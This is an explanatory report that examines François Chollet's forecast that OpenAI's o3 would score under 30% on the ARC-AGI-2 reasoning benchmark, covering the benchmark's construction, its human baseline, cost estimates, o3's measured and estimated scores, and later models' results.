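# Chollet's forecast that o3 would score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2

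## What did Chollet predict about o3, and why?

François Chollet is a computer scientist who in 2019 published a set of coloured-grid puzzles as a test of machine intelligence. On 20 December 2024 he reported that OpenAI's new model, o3, had beaten every earlier AI system on those puzzles by a wide margin. In the same post he predicted that o3 might score under 30% on a harder set that he and his colleagues were preparing, while a smart person with no training would score over 95%.

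The 2019 set is now called ARC-AGI-1, and the harder one is ARC-AGI-2. ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, and AGI for artificial general intelligence, which means roughly a system that can pick up new skills and handle unfamiliar problems as people do. ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation, maintains both sets and tests commercial models on them. It shares its name with a competition that Chollet and Mike Knoop launched in June 2024.

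Chollet designed the puzzles because he objected to how AI researchers measure progress. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a particular task is a poor guide to intelligence, because a developer can reach almost any level of skill with enough training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. This requires a test nobody can prepare for, so he gave every puzzle its own rule and relied only on background knowledge that small children have, such as an understanding of objects, counting and simple geometry.

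### The puzzles and the scoring

A task typically consists of two to five pairs of grids. Each pair shows an input and the output that an unstated rule produces from it. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. Grids can be as large as 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours.

Simon Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, described one of the simpler puzzles. The input grid holds coloured rectangles and some single blue squares. In the output, a blue line joins the blue squares, and the rectangles it crosses have turned blue while the others have kept their colour. The solver infers this rule by comparing the two grids, then applies it to a new grid with the squares and rectangles in other places.

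The answer must match the correct grid in size and in every cell. Solvers get two attempts at each test grid, and only one has to be correct (pass@2). Some tasks have more than one test grid, so a score on 100 tasks can be a fractional percentage such as 75.7%.

ARC-AGI-1 has 400 public training tasks, 400 public evaluation tasks and two hidden sets of 100 tasks each. ARC Prize doesn't show one of the hidden sets, the private set, to any outside company. But a model like o3 runs only on its owner's computers, so testing it means sending the tasks there. The organisers made the other hidden set, which they call semi-private, for this purpose. They have not published it, but Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *ARC Prize 2024* that sending tasks through commercial systems could leak them.

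### The December 2024 test

At the start of that December, the puzzles still looked hard for machines. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's standard model, had scored 5% on the semi-private set with one attempt per task. The best system in the 2024 competition had scored 55.5% on the private set. No one had won the $600,000 grand prize, which required 85%, and Chollet and colleagues took this as strong evidence that no solution yet existed.

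OpenAI's o3 is a reasoning model, a language model that writes out a long series of intermediate steps (its chain of thought) before it answers. ARC Prize tested it on the 100 semi-private tasks at two settings that OpenAI specified, and reported the results in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the post that also contains the forecast. At low compute, o3 made 6 attempts per task and scored 75.7%. At high compute, it made 1,024 attempts per task, used about 172 times as much computing power, and scored 87.5%. On the 400 public evaluation tasks, it scored 82.8% at low compute and 91.5% at high compute.

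The published totals average roughly 56,000 tokens (fragments of text) per sample at both settings, so the model made more attempts at the high setting, not longer ones. The version tested, later known as o3-preview, never went on sale.

The cost of the test is much less certain than the scores. At launch, ARC Prize listed the low setting at about $20 per task and withheld the cost of the high setting, which used 172 times as much compute. Multiplying by 172 gives about $3,400 per task. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the prices of o1-pro, a far more expensive OpenAI model, and Sherwood News reported that the high setting might then have cost up to $30,000 per task. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) gives $200 and $20,000 per task for the two settings. Since December 2025 ARC Prize's original post has used the price of another model, o3-pro, and lists $26 and $4,560. These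 revisions are based on list prices for other models, not on records of what OpenAI spent. People had solved the tasks for roughly $5 each.

OpenAI had also trained the model on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 puzzles. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so nobody outside OpenAI could say how much it had helped. Zvi Mowshowitz's *o3, Oh My* (2024) includes an exchange in which Rythm Garg of OpenAI replied that these puzzles were a tiny fraction of the training data and that the final model had received no extra tuning for them. The training set is meant for training, and most competition entries had trained on it much more. Still, practising on the format makes the test a somewhat weaker measure of how well a system handles unfamiliar problems.

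Melanie Mitchell, who studies abstraction in people and machines at the Santa Fe Institute, raised broader doubts the day after the announcement. In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, Mitchell (2024) called the result amazing but pointed out that a good solver was supposed to need little training or computation. She had first objected that "solving these tasks by brute-force compute defeats the original purpose", but then softened the phrase because a trained model generates its attempts intelligently. She also thought 100 tasks were too few for strong conclusions.

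Her main worry was that o3 might not have understood the ideas behind the puzzles. She recalled a neural network that had mastered the video game Breakout but did far worse when researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels. It had apparently learned what to do with particular patterns of pixels without learning the concept of a paddle. o3 might likewise have produced correct grids without understanding the concepts behind them.

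Mitchell's group later tested this on the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025, using simpler puzzles in the same format (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*). They asked for the rule as well as the grid. When o3 worked from text with medium reasoning effort and programming tools, about 27% of its correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea, for instance by relying on the numbers that stand for colours. For people the figure was about 7%, although the researchers could not classify roughly a fifth of the human rules. Mitchell's suspicion was therefore partly right, but most of o3's correct answers did rest on the intended idea. Newer results are also mixed. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) found that the best of their open-weight models solved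 fewer than 24% of tasks consistently, yet the models' internal representations grouped tasks by the kind of operation involved.

### The wording of the forecast

Chollet called o3 "a genuine breakthrough", but a few paragraphs later he explained why he did not think it was AGI. There he wrote that "early data points" suggested ARC-AGI-2 would still challenge o3, "potentially reducing its score to under 30% even at high compute". Willison copied the sentence the day the post was published, and the wording is still the same, although the prices in the post have changed more than once.

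"Potentially" is a large hedge. Read literally, the sentence means only that a score under 30% was possible, which no result could refute. Readers naturally took it to mean that such a score was likely, but Chollet gave no probability, and he could have written the same words whether he thought it 55% or 95% likely. He also didn't say how far below 30% he expected the score to fall. Scores of 29% and 2% would both fit the forecast, though they would lead to very different conclusions about the model.

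The phrase "even at high compute", however, makes the forecast stronger. The post reports two compute settings, and the phrase most naturally refers to the one with 1,024 samples per task. More samples had raised o3's score on ARC-AGI-1 by nearly 12 points, so Chollet's forecast covered the setting most favourable to the model.

Chollet set no date for his forecast. This matters less than usual because the forecast is about one model, so a later system scoring above 30% would not make it wrong. But checking it required someone to run o3-preview on the finished test, and Chollet did not control access to the model.

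Chollet did not publish the "early data points" he cited. Elsewhere in the post he mentioned early ARC-AGI-2 testing, but he did not say what had been tested, on how many puzzles, or whether o3 had attempted any. Chollet and colleagues date the first sessions with human volunteers to November 2024, so he may already have had some results from people. His own organisation was still assembling the benchmark, so he had more influence over its difficulty than forecasters normally have over what they predict.

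Chollet also claimed that "a smart human" would score over 95% without training. The word "smart" weakens this claim, which could be true even if the average person scored well below 95%. He may have based the number on two people who had tried the original private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and scored 97% and 98%. Mitchell cites an earlier estimate of about 85% for the average person, and that was on puzzles from the easier training set.

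Commenters soon dropped the forecast's hedges. In the reactions that Mowshowitz gathered, one commenter wrote as if o3 had already scored 30% on ARC-AGI-2 and concluded that its reasoning had not improved at all. Another, who posts as Roon, replied that its real performance there was much higher, though neither had a measurement to go on.

### Why he expected a low score

Chollet offered an account of how o3 works, which he labelled speculation. He described an ordinary language model as a store of millions of small programs absorbed from human writing. Given a prompt, the model retrieves the best-fitting program and applies it. In his view, this can produce great skill at familiar tasks but fails on new ones, which require combining old pieces into a new program. He thought this was why the GPT models had scored so poorly for years while growing enormously.

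Chollet thought o3 does the combining by searching through many possible chains of thought, each of which works as a program written in ordinary language. A second model presumably judges which ones look promising. He compared this to how AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, searches through possible moves. Such a search would explain why o3 could use tens of millions of tokens on one small puzzle.

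He saw two limits in this design. The first was that a chain of thought can't be run on the example grids to check its outputs, as a program can. Another model has to evaluate it instead, and that evaluation may be wrong on problems unlike those in the model's training. The second was that o3 depended on chains of thought that human experts had written or labelled, whereas AlphaZero had learned by playing against itself.

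Chollet did not connect the first limit to a low score on ARC-AGI-2, and he did not derive the 30% figure from anything. He wrote that the system's exact limitations were not yet clear. The first limit could still lead to a low score, because the judge is less reliable if the puzzles are stranger, and a thousand samples help less when nothing can pick out the good ones.

The account also had critics. Mitchell quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, who thought the talk of tree search was misguided and suspected that o3 was a single language model producing text in the usual way. OpenAI's Nat McAleese described its predecessor o1 as "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning (training by reward for good results), and o3 as a continuation of the same approach. If that is right, the second limit looks doubtful, because a model trained this way can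 improve from its own attempts. The forecast could still be right even if the theory is wrong, because Chollet said he based it on the early data.

Chollet's other evidence was that o3 missed 34 of the 400 public evaluation tasks even at high compute. Some of these, such as the puzzle with the blue squares, are very easy for people. He took such failures to indicate "fundamental differences with human intelligence".

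A more mundane explanation is that models have trouble reading large grids. In *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, Mikel Bober-Irizar (2024) sorted the tasks by size and found that models fail more often as the grids grow, while people do not. People see a grid as a picture, but the model receives it as rows of digits, where two vertically touching cells may be 60 tokens apart. In several cases o3 clearly had the right idea but produced a grid of the wrong size or skipped a row. Bober-Irizar also took 39 puzzles that o1-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, could solve, and doubled every row and column without changing the rule. o1-mini solved only 8 of the enlarged puzzles.

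This makes the failures weaker evidence about reasoning, but it hardly affects the case for the forecast. ARC-AGI-2 was going to have both larger grids and more complicated rules, so either explanation is a reason to expect o3 to do worse.

### What the forecast was meant to show, and what would have refuted it

Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when it becomes "simply impossible" to create tasks that are easy for regular people and hard for AI. A low score for o3 on ARC-AGI-2 would show that people could still create such tasks without relying on specialist knowledge.

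Chollet's argument therefore depends on the gap between the two scores. If o3 scored 20% and smart people scored 40%, ARC-AGI-2 would merely be a hard test. By this standard, a high score on any one benchmark also cannot establish AGI, because somebody may still come up with another set of puzzles, and ARC Prize had already begun work on a third. In a comment of 6 January 2025, which Willison reproduced, Chollet likewise wrote that passing ARC-AGI-1 "says rather little about how intelligent your system is".

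The fair reading of Chollet's forecast takes "potentially" as "probably" and the rest as stated. The forecast would then be wrong if o3-preview scored 30% or more on ARC-AGI-2, at high compute and under the usual two-attempt rule. Results from the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 are only indirect evidence, because that was a different model. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI confirmed that the released model was tuned for chat and products, was not directly trained on the puzzles, and had less computing power than the preview. Chollet's companion claim would be wrong if smart people with no training on the puzzles generally scored 95% or less.

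## How was ARC-AGI-2 built, and how well do people do on it?

ARC-AGI-2 came out on 24 March 2025, three months after Chollet's forecast, and kept the format and scoring rule of ARC-AGI-1. In its launch announcement, ARC Prize (2025) described 1,000 public training tasks, ranging from very easy to very hard, and three evaluation sets of 120 tasks each. One set is public. The other two, semi-private and private, are hidden and have the same roles as before.

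The organisers calibrated the evaluation sets by dividing up the tasks so that people would do about equally well on each set. Chollet and colleagues report that average human accuracy differs by at most one percentage point between sets. ARC-AGI-1 had no such guarantee, and its public evaluation set was generally easier than its private one, so developers couldn't tell from a good public score what to expect on the private tasks. When the sets are equally hard, a much lower score on the private tasks suggests that a system has learned the public tasks too specifically.

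### What changed from ARC-AGI-1

Work on the new benchmark began in late 2021, long before reasoning models existed. One problem it had to fix was the original benchmark's vulnerability to brute force. In the first ARC competition, in 2020, the best entry solved only 20% of the private tasks, but all the entries together solved 49%. According to Chollet and colleagues, the successful entries mostly used brute-force program search, which tries huge numbers of combinations of simple grid operations until one reproduces the examples. This method can solve a puzzle without anything like insight, and it does better on a faster computer. ARC Prize therefore removed from the evaluation sets every task that a 2020 entry had solved.

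The new tasks are also more complicated. Most ARC-AGI-1 tasks need only one or two steps of reasoning, according to a survey of the field, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). ARC-AGI-2 tasks generally have larger grids, more objects and several rules at once. The paper on the next benchmark in the series, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reports that people take an average of about 30 seconds on an ARC-AGI-1 task and 5 minutes on an ARC-AGI-2 task. Chollet and colleagues measured a shorter average of 2.7 minutes in their own study of ARC-AGI-2, which is still about five times the ARC-AGI-1 figure.

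ARC Prize had also studied where reasoning models went wrong and designed new tasks around three weaknesses. It illustrated each weakness with a public task that no leading reasoning model had solved by the launch.

Symbolic interpretation means treating a shape as a sign for something else. In the example task, coloured rectangles with holes in them serve as a key, and each of the other shapes takes the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes. Models checked for symmetry and tried mirroring the shapes, but did not treat the rectangles as signs for anything.

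Compositional reasoning means combining several rules, or carrying out steps that depend on one another. In one task, the solver must place objects one after another, and each object's position and direction depend on the one before. ARC Prize found that models could consistently discover and apply a single rule but struggled when rules interacted.

Contextual rule application means applying a rule differently depending on some detail of the grid. In ARC Prize's example, the solver picks out shapes and stacks them on the left or right, depending on the colour of the outline. A model can find the stacking rule and still put the shapes on the wrong side.

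These descriptions treat the failures as failures of reasoning. The larger grids may have contributed too, as Bober-Irizar's enlarged puzzles suggest.

### The human study

To find out which tasks people could solve, Chollet and colleagues tested 407 volunteers between November 2024 and May 2025, mostly in San Diego. They describe the volunteers as the general public, from a wide range of occupations, but don't explain how they recruited them. About 70% of those who registered turned up. Participants sat in a conference room, completed a short tutorial and worked alone at a computer. They were paid $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task they solved. Performance had no clear relationship with occupation, mathematical background, programming skill or self-reported puzzle-solving ability.

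A task could enter the evaluation sets only if at least two people had solved it within two attempts. On average, nine or ten people tried each task. Chollet and colleagues judged the tasks that failed this requirement too hard and set them aside. They moved tasks that most people found easy into the training set.

The requirement was a little looser than it sounds, because a task could pass the first screening if two people had solved any one of its test grids, and almost a third of the tasks tested had more than one. But the researchers also report that each task in the evaluation sets was completed by two testers.

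### Why people score both 100% and 60%

At launch, ARC Prize listed a "human panel" at 100% and the average participant at 60%. The 100% means that at least two people solved each task, not that any one person scored 100%. The panel's score was guaranteed because ARC Prize had removed every task that fewer than two people solved.

A small example shows how little these two figures reveal about individuals. Suppose that five people each try the same five tasks:

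| | A | B | C | D | E | Average | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group: tasks solved | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 60% | 100% |
| Second group: tasks solved | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 100% |

In the first group, each person solves a different set of three tasks, so every task has three solvers but nobody scores above 60%. In the second group, A and B solve everything and the others do badly. ARC Prize's method would give 100% and 60% for each group.

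The average is uncertain because it depends on which tasks and attempts are counted. Across all the candidate tasks, including those later dropped, people succeeded in 62% of 13,405 attempts at test grids. For the finished benchmark, Chollet and colleagues give 66% of attempts, or 75% when they average the success rates of individual tasks. The benchmark's code repository, ARC Prize's *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*, gives 66% for just the public evaluation tasks. This is hard to reconcile with 60% for the semi-private set if the two sets match to within a percentage point.

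A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, gives a lower estimate of about 53% for the semi-private set. A chart in the technical paper suggests that an average of 4.8 people solved each of those tasks, and the post divides this by the nine or so who tried. But nine is the average across all tasks in the study. If only eight people tried the typical semi-private task, the result would be 60%.

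All these figures probably understate what the participants could have done. Chollet and colleagues counted viewing a task for more than five seconds as an attempt, so a person who glanced at a hard puzzle and moved on could be counted as failing it. The payment scheme encouraged people to skip hard tasks because, as the LessWrong post points out, someone who has 90 minutes and is paid $5 for each solution can earn more that way.

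### Would a smart person score over 95%?

Testing Chollet's 95% claim directly would require smart people to attempt a complete evaluation set, which the study wasn't designed to have them do. Participants tried an average of 33 test grids each, from a pool of more than 1,800. Chollet and colleagues plotted each person's accuracy against their speed and found that both varied considerably, but gave no figure for the best performers.

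The raw data are public, so anyone could count the participants who scored above 95%, but the count would be hard to interpret. Someone who solves 85% of such grids in the long run will still get at least 32 out of 33 right about 3% of the time, and many of the grids came from tasks that never entered the evaluation sets.

The claim depends on whether the same people solve all the hard tasks. If success is mainly a matter of ability, a person in the top tenth might solve almost everything, including tasks that four out of five people fail. But if success often depends on happening to have the right idea, even very clever people will miss a fair number of tasks.

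*ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* gives some reasons to suspect that some tasks met the two-person requirement by luck. More than 300 candidate tasks failed it, so the designers often misjudged what people could solve, and some equally hard tasks must have passed by chance. For example, if only one person in nine can solve a task and nine people try it, the task has about a 26% chance of getting the two solvers it needs. Other tasks may have more than one reasonable answer. ARC Prize says that some tasks are ambiguous and that this is one reason it allows two attempts.

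The aims of the new benchmark also give some reason to doubt the 95% claim. Chollet and colleagues listed among ARC-AGI-1's faults that highly intelligent people could solve over 97% of the tasks without much effort, so the test couldn't measure the full range of human ability. At least some smart people would score below that level on a test that corrected this fault. The claim may be based on the scores of the two early testers, but they had taken the older, easier test.

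The claim is therefore unproven, and the score seems too high for smart people in general. They could miss at most five of 120 tasks, while an average participant scoring 60% would miss 48. The claim is more plausible for an exceptional puzzle-solver with unlimited time. But Chollet's larger argument depended only on a wide gap between people and machines, and there was one at launch, when people averaged 60% and public AI systems had single-digit scores.

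### Did Chollet shape the test to fit his forecast?

When building ARC-AGI-2, Chollet's team removed tasks that simple programs could solve and added kinds of tasks that reasoning models did poorly on. One of the team's aims was for AI to score low, so Chollet's forecast partly described the test he intended to build.

In Chollet's defence, the team couldn't make the puzzles as hard as it liked, because people had to be able to solve them. The team rejected hundreds of tasks under this requirement, but the requirement was loose, since a task could stay in the benchmark even if most people failed it.

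The average scores are a better defence. ARC Prize lists average human scores of 64.2% on ARC-AGI-1 and 60% on ARC-AGI-2. The comparison is rough because the older figure appears to come from online workers and the newer one from people paid to take the test in person. Still, it suggests that the designers made the puzzles much harder for machines while people solved them almost as often, though more slowly.

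How much the objection matters depends on what a low score is meant to show. Chollet wanted to show that people could still create tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI, and the natural way to do that is to create some on purpose. A low score would be weaker evidence about o3's general ability, because the designers had deliberately chosen the kinds of task that models did badly on.

The objection would be more serious if the team had discarded tasks because o3 could solve them. That would guarantee o3 a low score however capable it was, and a different model might do better simply because no one had removed the tasks it could solve.

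The evidence on whether tasks were selected to defeat AI models is incomplete. The notes to a launch-day interview, *ARC Prize v2 Launch! (Francois Chollet and Mike Knoop)* (2025), describe the tasks as "adversarially selected so that frontier reasoning models can't solve them", but that is the programme's wording. Chollet and colleagues write that they selected tasks using human results, removed near-duplicates and checked for errors, but they don't mention filtering against AI models. On the benchmark's web page, they add that "existing AI testing" helped with calibration, but they don't name the systems.

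o3's mistakes may well have influenced the design in a more general way. In December 2024 ARC Prize published the model's attempts at the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks and asked readers what features would make new tasks harder for it. Learning from a model's mistakes is a milder form of selection than throwing out every puzzle it gets right.

It seems unlikely that ARC Prize filtered the newly written tasks directly against o3. At launch, it was still waiting for access to a production version of o3, and it estimated the preview model's score from tasks carried over from ARC-AGI-1.

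The older tasks give more reason for suspicion. ARC Prize estimated that o3 would score about 4% at low compute, although it had solved roughly 76 of the 100 semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks at that setting. Removing the tasks open to brute force can't explain the whole drop. If 49 of the 100 tasks were removed, as the 2020 results would suggest, and all 24 of o3's failures were among the remaining 51, o3 would still have solved 27 of those, or 53%. ARC Prize may have kept mostly tasks that o3 had failed, or it may have moved many of the easier ones into the training set based on the human study. The launch announcement doesn't explain how ARC Prize derived the 4% from the carried-over tasks, so the figure may not be a simple score on them.

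## What did o3 score, and did the forecast come true?

In March 2025, ARC Prize published two ARC-AGI-2 estimates for o3-preview, the model Chollet was writing about, but it never published a full test of that model. All the measured scores are for a different model, which OpenAI released as o3 in April 2025.

### The estimates for o3-preview

When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it estimated that o3-preview would score about 4% at low compute and might score "up to 15-20%" at high compute, at a cost of thousands of dollars per task. On a set of 120 tasks, those scores equal about 5 tasks and 18 to 24 tasks, and Chollet's 30% threshold equals 36.

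ARC Prize extrapolated both estimates from puzzles carried over from ARC-AGI-1, so they don't reflect how o3-preview would have handled the new tasks, some of which ARC Prize designed to target the weaknesses of reasoning models. Chollet and colleagues say they preferred to put new tasks in the hidden sets and left previously public ones in the public set. Official scores come from the semi-private set, which may therefore be harder for a model than the carried-over puzzles, in which case the estimates are too high.

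They could also be too low. If ARC Prize kept some puzzles partly because o3-preview had failed them, a fresh attempt would probably go a little better, since some of those failures would have been bad luck. ARC Prize didn't say how many carried-over puzzles it used and gave no margin of error, so it's hard to tell which problem matters more.

Other OpenAI models did even worse at launch. ARC Prize listed o1-pro at 1%, which was also an estimate from partial results. The small reasoning model o3-mini scored 0.0% at high effort. GPT-4.5, a large language model without extended reasoning, also scored 0.0%.

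Scores this low are unreliable. By mid-May, Chollet and colleagues listed o3-mini at 3.0%, again at high effort. They generally don't treat scores under 5% as meaningful, because a system can get a few tasks right with crude rules or by chance. Even the program that won the 2020 competition, long before reasoning models, scored 1.6%.

### The tests of the released o3

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, and ARC Prize published its first results for o3 six days later. The model scored 1.9% at low reasoning effort, for $1.22 per task, and 2.9% at medium effort, for $2.52. That is between two and four tasks out of 120.

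At high effort, the model mostly timed out or returned nothing. It answered only 15 of the 120 tasks and got about one of them right, an accuracy of 6%. Gary Marcus's *OpenAI’s dirty December o3 demo doesn’t readily replicate* quotes Mike Knoop of ARC Prize as saying the attempt had used up a test budget of more than $50,000.

ARC Prize declined to rank the result. The answers that came back first were more often correct, and the missing ones tended to be for tasks that models failed at lower effort. The 15 answered tasks were therefore probably easier than the full set. Counting all the missing answers as wrong would have given a score under 1%, but that score would mostly have measured how often the connection failed.

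Complete results for high effort appeared in ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, first published in June 2025. o3 scored 6.5% at $0.83 per task. o3-pro, a version that uses more computing power, scored 4.9% at $7.55 per task. The models solved about eight and six tasks respectively, so the difference could easily be chance.

The complete results also show that ARC Prize was right to distrust the partial ones. In April, o3 solved 82% of the 37 ARC-AGI-1 tasks it answered, but it scored 60.8% on the full set. A smaller model, o4-mini, got 18% of its 11 ARC-AGI-2 answers right in the partial results, but scored 6.1% on the full set. o3's ARC-AGI-2 score barely changed, but the April score rested on about one correct answer, so the match is weak evidence that the partial results were reliable.

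High effort now cost less per task than medium effort had in April, even though ARC Prize had found that o3 used more tokens at high effort on the same puzzles. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI had lowered its price per token.

### How the two models differed

The table gives the scores of both models. "Low" and "high" refer to the number of samples for o3-preview, but to reasoning effort for the released models.

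| Model and setting | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per ARC-AGI-2 task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, low compute | 75.7% | about 4% (estimate) | $200 (estimate) |
| o3-preview, high compute | 87.5% | up to 15–20% (estimate) | thousands of dollars (estimate) |
| Released o3, low effort | 41% | 1.9% | $1.22 |
| Released o3, medium effort | 53% | 2.9% | $2.52 |
| Released o3, high effort | 60.8% | 6.5% | $0.83 |
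| o3-pro, high effort | 59.3% | 4.9% | $7.55 |

The released o3 had less computing power than o3-preview, was not trained directly on the puzzles, and had extra tuning for chat and other products. ARC Prize thought it had probably still had some indirect exposure to the puzzles, because they are on the internet. OpenAI confirmed two other differences. The released o3 was a different model, and it accepted images, while o3-preview worked only with text. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* describes the released model as smaller. Dataconomy quotes OpenAI's Wenda Zhou as calling it "more optimized for real-world use cases" and for speed.

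Together, these changes lowered o3's score on ARC-AGI-1 substantially. Even at high effort, the released o3 scored 15 points lower than o3-preview at low compute and 27 points lower than o3-preview at high compute. The scores don't show how much each change contributed.

o3's scores on a maths test suggest that the missing puzzle training was not the whole reason. Dataconomy reports that OpenAI had claimed o3 scored over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems, using a great deal of computing power. The research group Epoch AI later measured about 10% for the released model. Training on coloured-grid puzzles is unlikely to explain that gap, though differences in how the two organisations ran the test might.

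Marcus took the lower ARC-AGI-1 scores as a sign that the December result "doesn't readily replicate". This is somewhat unfair, because ARC Prize had run the December test itself and was now testing a different model. But he had a point about verification, because OpenAI never sold o3-preview and outsiders couldn't repeat the test.

### How much more computing did o3-preview use?

One difference between o3-preview and the released o3 is cost. Estimates for o3-preview at high compute range from $4,560 per ARC-AGI-1 task, ARC Prize's current figure, to the roughly $30,000 that Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s o3 costs way, way more than you think*. The released o3 cost $0.50 per task on the same set at high effort, so the preview was roughly 9,000 to 60,000 times as expensive.

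But price is only a rough guide to compute, because these estimates rely on other models' list prices and OpenAI can change a price without changing the model.

Comparing o3-preview with o3-pro avoids part of this problem, because the $4,560 figure uses o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens. o3-pro cost $4.16 per task on ARC-AGI-1, which buys about 52,000 tokens at that price. o3-preview generated slightly more than that in each of its 1,024 samples, so by this measure it generated roughly 1,100 times as much text as o3-pro. This ratio isn't an exact measure of computing power, because a larger model does more calculation for each token.

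The samples are also why the released model's high effort setting can't substitute for the December test. Reasoning effort controls how long a model works on an answer, but for o3-preview, OpenAI told ARC Prize to set a separate parameter for the number of samples. Systems that sample this way typically choose a final answer by a vote or some other agreement.

### Was Chollet right?

Chollet's forecast was right for the o3 that people could use. Its best score was 6.5%, less than a quarter of his threshold, and o3-pro did no better. A model that could solve 30% of such tasks would be expected to solve 36 out of 120, and bad luck can't plausibly explain a result of eight. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that other systems passed 30% by late 2025, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 31%, but the forecast was only about o3.

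Chollet's wording better fits o3-preview at high compute, but the forecast is unconfirmed for that model. The main evidence is ARC Prize's estimate that it would score 15–20%. Even at 20%, the model would be 12 tasks short of 30%, so the forecast was probably right. But the estimate comes from Chollet's own organisation, and there are reasons to think the real margin could have been smaller.

The 4% estimate for o3-preview at low compute looks surprisingly low, since the released o3 scored 6.5% despite being much weaker than o3-preview on ARC-AGI-1. Perhaps o3-preview's training on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles helped it there without helping much on ARC-AGI-2. But the estimate may simply have been too low. If o3-preview would have scored 6.5% at low compute, and the high-compute estimate was too low by the same proportion, the high-compute range of 15–20% becomes about 24–33%, which includes the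 30% threshold.

It is also unclear how much the extra samples would have helped. o3-preview scored 4% at low compute, so to reach 30% at high compute, it would have had to solve 27% of the tasks it had missed. ARC Prize's estimate implies that it would have solved only 11–17% of them. In the December test, high compute roughly halved the number of failures on both the semi-private and the public tasks. The new tasks are harder, so a smaller gain is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

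### Why the 3% doesn't settle the matter

The score most often quoted for o3 on ARC-AGI-2 is 3%, as in the title of a May 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. The post specifies that this is the medium-effort result, which ARC Prize first reported as 2.9% and later listed as 3.0%. The post treats the score as clear evidence that the best AI models fall far short of human general intelligence.

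The 3% score doesn't show whether Chollet was right about o3-preview, because it comes from a different model run at medium effort and without the 1,024 samples. It doesn't rule out a much higher score with heavy sampling.

If a model finds the correct grid in one attempt out of ten, and its wrong grids are all different, it will fail the task about 81% of the time with two attempts. With 1,024 samples, it will produce the correct grid about 100 times, and a vote will select it. But extra samples don't help on a task where the model never finds the correct grid. Neither the 3% score nor the 6.5% score at high effort distinguishes between these two kinds of failure, although the 6.5% is a better measure of what the released model could do.

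Only a run of o3-preview on ARC-AGI-2 could settle the question. Running 120 tasks would cost about $547,000 at $4,560 per task, or $2.4 million at the $20,000 per task that Chollet and colleagues give. ARC Prize's leaderboard shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. OpenAI could still run the test if it has kept the model. At launch, ARC Prize promised to replace its estimates with full results once it had them. But the notes to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, which also covers the older benchmarks, still describe one ARC-AGI-2 score as an estimate from partial testing.

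## How have later models scored, and what explains the rise?

Other models passed Chollet's 30% mark in November 2025, eleven months after his forecast, and a year later the best score was 95.8%. Most of the rise came between November 2025 and February 2026, when the best score went from just under 30% to about 85%.

The table shows the leading scores over time. The first three come from Wizwand's *Abstraction and Reasoning on ARC-AGI 2 (public evaluation)*. Although that title mentions the public evaluation, the list's scores for o3, o3-pro and o4-mini match ARC Prize's verified scores, so its other scores are probably verified too. The scores for late 2025 come from ARC Prize (2025), TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) and *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, which also gives the 85%. The scores from June 2026 on come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't list costs.

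| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 8.6% | – |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 16% | – |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 18.3% | – |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 45% | $77.16 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Poetiq's system, using Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | $30.57 |
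| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think, updated | 85% | – |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | – |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | – |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | – |
| 2 September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% | – |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | – |

Google's two Gemini 3 models probably earned the first verified scores above 30%. A system by the researcher Jeremy Berman had earlier reached 29.4%. Wizwand lists CoreThink Meta-Classifier at 30.8%, but it dates every entry April 2026, even o3's, so we can't tell from its list whether CoreThink passed 30% before Google.

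Costs fell even faster than scores rose. Within weeks, GPT-5.2 beat Gemini 3 Deep Think's 45% at $1.90 per task, about a fortieth of the cost. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that this is also less than the $5 ARC Prize had paid people for each task they solved.

The differences between the top scores mean little. GPT-6.2 leads GPT-6 by 0.8 points, or one task out of 120. But GPT-6.2 was the first model to score above 95%, the level Chollet had expected of a smart person.

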